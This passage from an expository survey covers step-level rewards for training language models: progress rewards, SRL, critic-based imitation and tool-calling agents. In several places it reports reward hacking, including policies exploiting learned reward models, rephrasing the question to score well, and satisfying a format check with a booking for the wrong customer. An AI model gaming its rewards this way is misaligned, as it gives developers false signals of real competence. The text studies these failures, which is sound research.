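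These reasons come from the early stages of one project, not from a controlled comparison. But reward hacking has also been reported outside DeepSeek. *VeriGate* (2026) cites other work in which policies trained directly on process scores learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

DeepSeek still made some use of demonstrations and learned rewards. R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so the developers first trained the final model, R1, on thousands of examples in a more readable style. They also used a learned reward for helpfulness, which no simple rule can check. They added it only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final round of reinforcement learning, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

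### Progress as a change in the chance of success

In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) had already proposed rewarding each step for raising the chance of a correct final answer, rather than judging whether the step itself is correct. They treat every line as a step. To estimate the chance, a program generates many continuations from the same point and counts how many reach a correct answer. A network then learns to predict the results.

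The table shows how this could work for Ann's problem, with n as the number of notebooks. The chances are invented.

| Step | Chance before | Chance after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| She bought 8 − n pens | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Notebooks cost more than pens | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| So 3(8 − n) + 5n = 35 | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.6 |
| No, the total is 30, so 24 + 2n = 30 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| So n = 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 |

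The second step is true but useless, so it earns no reward. The rewards add up to 0.6, the difference between the final result of 1 and the initial chance of 0.4, so making a mistake and correcting it brings no extra reward. This resembles potential-based shaping. However, Setlur and colleagues add only a step's own change in the chance to its usual credit for the final answer, so the shaping theorem's guarantee does not apply.

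The chance of success depends on the *prover*, Setlur and colleagues' term for the model that completes the solution. If the prover is the policy being trained, the step rewards add nothing, because reinforcement learning from final answers already estimates the same changes in the chance of success. A very weak prover fails after almost any step and a very strong one succeeds, so neither one's success rate distinguishes good steps from bad ones.

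They therefore often use a "best of K" prover, which gives the policy K attempts and keeps the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of K succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴷ. Suppose the policy's own chance is 0.10 after one step and 0.20 after another:

| Prover | After the worse step | After the better step | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
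| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.03 |

Best of 4 separates the two steps most clearly. Its scores also guided a small model's search for solutions better than those from best of 2 or best of 32.

In reinforcement learning, progress rewards raised accuracy by more than seven percentage points over outcome rewards alone. Earlier process rewards with automatic labels had gained only one or two points. Training with progress rewards also reached the same accuracy as outcome rewards in about one-sixth as many training iterations, but this comparison doesn't count the many additional continuations needed to produce the labels.

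A weak prover can also help a stronger policy. The best prover for a nine-billion-parameter model had two billion parameters. According to the paper's theory, a good prover must distinguish between the policy's steps without ranking them too differently from how the policy does.

Rewarding each step for the chance of success after it, rather than for the change in that chance, can fail badly. When Setlur and colleagues did this with a strong prover, the resulting policies only rephrased the question. Each rephrasing scored well because the prover could still solve the problem after it. The failure is similar to that of a robot that lingers at a high progress score.

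### Step rewards from expert solutions

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, get step rewards directly from worked solutions. Their method, SRL, works as follows:

1. Cut an expert solution into its numbered steps.
2. Show the policy the problem and the expert's steps up to some point.
3. Let the policy reason privately and then write the next step.
4. Reward that step for its similarity to the expert's. A badly formatted response gets −1.

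The similarity is 2M/T, where M is the length of the matching passages and T is the combined length of the two steps. The comparison excludes the private reasoning. Because the policy always continues from the expert's work, it can practise a late step before it can do the early ones.

The measure compares text and does not check the mathematics, so a wrong step can score higher than a correct one. If the expert's next step is "2x = 6" and the program compares characters, the wrong step "2x = 8" scores 10/12 = 0.83, while the correct step "x = 3" scores 8/11 = 0.73.

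Deng and colleagues trained a model with seven billion parameters on up to 1,000 difficult problems that DeepSeek-R1 had solved. The table gives the average of seven scores on four sets of maths problems.

| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| No further training | 24.6% |
| Fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning | 16.6% |
| Reward for the final answer | 24.5% |
| Reward for the final answer, starting near the end of the solution | 26.6% |
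| Reward for similarity to the whole solution | 25.9% |
| Reward for similarity at each step (SRL) | 26.9% |
| SRL, then reward for the final answer | 28.3% |

(The paper gives SRL's average as 27.6%, but the seven scores it lists average 26.9%.)

Cloning made the model considerably worse. SRL did better than the plain final reward, but it was only 0.3 points ahead of the method that starts near the end of the solution. That method is similar to what Salimans and Chen did in an Atari game. Much of SRL's gain depended on dropping problems where all the policy's attempts scored about the same. Without this filter, the average was 24.7%, about the same as with no further training.

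The researchers also applied SRL to software repair, using 5,000 recordings of another language model doing this work. They rewarded the model they were training only for the commands it sent to the computer, not for its explanations. On a standard test, it fixed 8.6% of the problems, compared with 4.2% for a fine-tuned model with the same starting point. The fine-tuned model was trained on different recordings in an earlier project, so the method may not explain the entire difference.

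*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) instead uses inverse reinforcement learning and rewards the whole answer. A critic compares an expert's answer with the policy's answer to the same question and tries to identify the expert's. The policy gets a reward if the critic chooses wrongly, and both can get a smaller reward if the critic calls a tie. The same language model serves as both critic and policy.

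As in adversarial imitation with robots, once the policy matches the expert, a critic that evaluates one answer at a time can do no better than chance at telling which of them produced it. A critic that compares pairs of answers can rate them as tied.

| Task | Fine-tuning | Critic's reward | Reward from checking the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 from four numbers | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
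| General maths problems | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's | 5.9% | 25.0% | Not possible |

On the number puzzle, the critic's reward worked nearly as well as checking the answer. The gap was larger on general maths, where judging an answer can be as hard as finding one. The method is most useful for tasks such as poetry, which no program can check, but GPT-5 judged the poems, so the poetry result depends on GPT-5's preferences.

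The learned reward also has the usual ambiguity of inverse reinforcement learning, since the critic might identify the expert's output by its style instead of its quality. Cai and colleagues say that future work should make the reward easier to interpret.

### Training agents to use tools

Many language models now act as agents that search databases, run programs or operate software over several turns. Poor intermediate rewards can make these agents perform worse. *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration* (2026) trained customer-service agents with a simulated customer and found that simple rewards for each turn lowered performance by up to 14 percentage points.

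The rewards did not reliably separate good attempts from bad ones. For example, if the model looks up bookings more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, a bonus for each lookup can push training toward failure. The remedy was to examine recorded attempts, set the rewards according to what distinguished success from failure, and change how the algorithm combined them with the final reward. On a test of airline customer service, this raised one model's success rate from 58.0% to 69.5% and a smaller model's from 63.8% to 66.7%.

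Even accurate step scores can make a weak reward. In *PAIR* (2026), a network estimated whether each step was correct, but attempts at the same task tended to get similar scores. GRPO learns from score differences among those attempts, so the scores soon provided little training signal.

Several other methods from 2026 limit what a step score can do:

- *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026) gives partial credit only to failed attempts, to rank them by how close they came to success.
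- *Process Reward Informed Tree Rollout for Effective Multi-Turn RL* (2026) uses step scores only to decide where to spend more attempts, and leaves the final reward unchanged.
- *Screenshots or Tools?* (2026) pays each bonus for using a tool only once per attempt, so the agent gains nothing by repeating a call. The standard MineRL rewards in Minecraft had the same safeguard.
- *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned score with a program that checks each step against rules, such as whether it returns the right type of data.

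A rule of the last kind is harder to exploit than a learned score, but it may check only the form of a step. In that case, an agent can satisfy the rule with a correctly formatted booking for the wrong customer.

Recordings of experts using tools can also help. *PACT* (2026) gives the agent access to an expert's tool calls and their results during training, but removes the final answer so that the agent cannot copy it. According to *Why Multi-Step Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Collapses and How Supervisory Signals Fix It* (2026), researchers have mostly studied combinations of expert recordings and reinforcement learning on single-turn problems such as mathematics. It is much less clear how well these combinations work for tool use over many turns.

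### Several valid solutions and missing searches

A problem can have valid solutions with hardly any steps in common. One solution to Ann's problem uses the equation 3(8 − n) + 5n = 30. Another starts with eight pens, which would leave $6 unspent. Replacing a pen with a notebook uses $2 of that, so she bought three notebooks.

A check of the final answer accepts both solutions, and a progress reward should too, as long as the prover can continue from either. SRL gives a low reward to a policy that starts with the eight pens if the expert started with the equation. The problem is less serious at later steps, because the policy's input already shows which method the expert chose, but the policy can still get a low reward when two steps could come in either order. Treating the steps as partially ordered would allow for either sequence. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs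 solutions that divide cleanly into steps.

Written solutions also tend to leave out the search that produced them. A mathematician may try three approaches and publish only the one that worked. A step reward based on the published proof gives no credit for recognising a dead end.

Labels from people can have the same effect. Uesato and colleagues count every step after the first major mistake as wrong, even if the solution later corrects the mistake. This would penalise stopping to reconsider, a habit R1-Zero developed during training. Under the labelling rules in *VersaPRM* (2025), however, a step can still be good if it corrects an earlier mistake or follows a logical approach that turns out not to work.

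A model can learn to search without seeing searches in demonstrations. On the number puzzle, the policy of Cai and colleagues learned to try combinations, reject them and go back, because it was rewarded for its answer and was free to reason in any way. Its accuracy rose from 33.1% to 61.3% as the limit on its response grew from 256 to 4,096 tokens (words or parts of words), while the fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7%. Demonstrations that include search do not always help. In the SRL experiments, fine-tuning on DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning, which includes its search, lowered scores.

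### How far the robot findings apply

Some findings from robotics clearly apply to language models. A policy learns little from a final reward if it never succeeds, and a policy trained on learned scores exploits the errors in them. Demonstrations often work best when followed by practice.

The main difference from robotics is that a program can check many of a language model's answers with very little effort, so developers often don't need the learned reward that a robot may require.

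Language models can also make attempts much faster than robots can. R1-Zero's training used about 5.3 million solutions. A single robot making one attempt per minute would need ten years to make as many. A program can also return exactly to any point in a written solution, which is rarely practical with a physical robot. Being able to return to each step makes it feasible to estimate the chance of success from there.

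The text also contains the whole history of the attempt, so the policy can see what it has already done. A robot looking at a closed drawer may have no such record. Tool use is closer to robotics because actions change things outside the text, such as a customer's booking, and the agent may not see every change. Some actions are also irreversible, so an agent that cancels a ticket before checking the refund rules may be unable to get it back.
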